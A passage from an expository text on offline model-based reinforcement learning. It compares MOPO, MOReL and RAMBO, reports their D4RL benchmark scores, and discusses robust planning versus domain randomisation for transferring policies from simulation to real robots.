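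In practice, they train four networks from different random starting points. They treat a pair as unknown if the predictions of any two networks differ by more than a threshold, which they tune. The halting rule is the same as in the theory, but agreement between networks has replaced the guarantee of accuracy. (Both MOPO and MOReL also assume known rewards in their theory. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses a version of MOReL that learns them.)

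Halting is stricter than a penalty because it ends the run at the first unknown state-action pair. Yu and colleagues argue that a penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps to reach a better, familiar region. However, a penalty that is too small may not stop the policy from exploiting an error.

### RAMBO: training the model against the policy

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, in *RAMBO-RL* (2022), return to an explicit adversary. They do without a separate estimate of uncertainty and train the model itself to make the policy fail:

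1. Fit a neural model to the log.
2. Improve the policy on short simulated runs.
3. Adjust the model to lower the policy's value, with a penalty if it fits the log less well.
4. Repeat the last two steps.

In the theory behind this method, the uncertainty set contains every model whose squared total variation distance from the fitted one, averaged over the log, is below a limit. This set is close to the L1 ball. Suppose the shop limits the average squared L1 error to 0.01 over its original log of 1,200 newsletter and 80 voucher records. An adversary that changes only newsletters can use an error of about 0.1, and one that changes only vouchers can use 0.4. These are the radii that the shop got from Weissman's inequality, because both methods make the permitted error inversely proportional to the square root of the record count. Unlike with the L1 ball, the adversary can't use both errors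 in full at once, so the set isn't rectangular.

Of the three systems, RAMBO stays closest to the original problem because it still maximises a worst-case return. But the adversary is now a network that improves in small steps, and it may not find the worst model in the set. If it doesn't, the resulting return is higher than the true worst case, so it isn't a valid lower bound. In the third step, a hand-set weight replaces the limit on the error, so the planner doesn't choose a confidence level.

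### How the neural methods compare with nominal planning

Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with MBPO, an earlier method that plans in a learned neural model without the penalty. They used twelve data sets from D4RL, a public benchmark, covering three simulated robots and four data sources. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. The table shows scores averaged over the three robots and includes the results Kidambi and colleagues report for MOReL on the same benchmark.

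| Source of the data | Imitating the data | Nominal (MBPO) | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 4.5 | 14.6 | 20.2 | 38.8 |
| Partly trained policy | 23.9 | 15.3 | 29.4 | 71.8 |
| Everything recorded during training | 20.5 | 39.8 | 53.2 | 61.2 |
| Partly trained policy and expert | 51.4 | 24.4 | 43.9 | 85.9 |
| Average | 25.1 | 23.5 | 36.7 | 64.4 |

Nominal planning did slightly worse overall than copying the data. MOPO had a higher average than nominal planning on eleven of the twelve data sets, with six random seeds each. On five of those eleven, the difference was smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations across seeds, so the overall pattern is more convincing than the individual results.

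The exception was the hopper with data that included an expert. MOPO scored 23.7 there, compared with 56.0 for nominal planning and 111.9 for imitation. The penalty made the result worse, even though the log contained nearly everything the planner needed. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) describes a more general problem in which MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance from data that contain it.

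MOReL scored 108.7 on that data set, so caution itself wasn't the cause. But MOReL did worse than MOPO on all four data sets for another robot, the half-cheetah. The two systems also train the policy differently, so the table doesn't show whether halting is better than a penalty.

Kidambi and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, training the nominal planner's policy in the same way as MOReL's but without the HALT state. Nominal planning worked well at first, about as well as some earlier model-free methods. On three of the four robots, its true performance then often fell sharply after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement, while MOReL's kept rising or stayed level. This is the optimizer's curse over time, since each further round may exploit another error in the model. Stopping early would have avoided much of the damage, but the decline isn't visible in the planner's own simulator.

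In the same experiments, the return in MOReL's pessimistic model never rose much above the true return, so the heuristic acted like a lower bound on these tasks, although no theorem guaranteed that it would.

MOReL's results depended heavily on the quality of the data. For a four-legged robot called Ant, its average return was 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with data from a random one, and the random-data result varied by only 3 across seeds. Ant earns about 1 per step for staying upright over 1,000 steps, so with random data MOReL had probably learned to stand still. The robust policy in the grid experiment by Laroche and colleagues failed in much the same way, by staying where it had the most records.

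Caution helped most clearly when the task changed. Yu and colleagues used data from an Ant that had learned to run straight ahead, but changed the reward to favor running at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO's average return was 2,531, compared with 14 for nominal planning and 2,312 for the best run in the data. On a second task, in which a running half-cheetah had to jump, MOPO averaged 4,017 and nominal planning averaged 2,971. Both tests changed only the rewards and kept the robots' physics the same.

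### From simulators to robots

All these tests ran in the physics simulator that produced the data, so they show how the methods handle limited data, but not what happens when the real system differs from the one in the log.

That difference is the main difficulty in training robots in simulation. Panaganti and Kalathil list sensor noise, delays, friction and mass as typical sources. As with the two hospitals, the planner needs a fixed allowance to cover the difference.

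An L1 ball is an awkward way to express that allowance. If friction is higher than the simulator assumes, it is higher everywhere, but a rectangular adversary can raise it in one state and lower it in the next. Even a slight change in friction can also produce an L1 distance close to 2 if the simulator is almost deterministic.

A more natural set contains one simulator for each plausible combination of friction, mass and delay, and the adversary must choose a single combination for the whole run. That set isn't rectangular, so the robust recursion can't solve the planning problem exactly. A common alternative, domain randomisation, trains the policy on many randomly chosen combinations and maximises its average return over them.

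A policy with a high average return can still fail in some simulators. Suppose one policy earns 100 in nine out of ten simulators and 0 in the tenth, while another earns 80 in all ten. Domain randomisation selects the first because its average is 90, while robust planning selects the second because its worst return is 80. If the real robot is like the tenth simulator, only the robust choice works. If the robot's friction is outside the range the engineers considered, neither method offers a guarantee.

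Panaganti and Kalathil report that their robust policies handled parameter changes on two benchmark problems. Those tests were also simulated, and the researchers could choose which parameters to change and by how much. An engineer with a real robot has to set the range before knowing how much the simulator differs from the robot.
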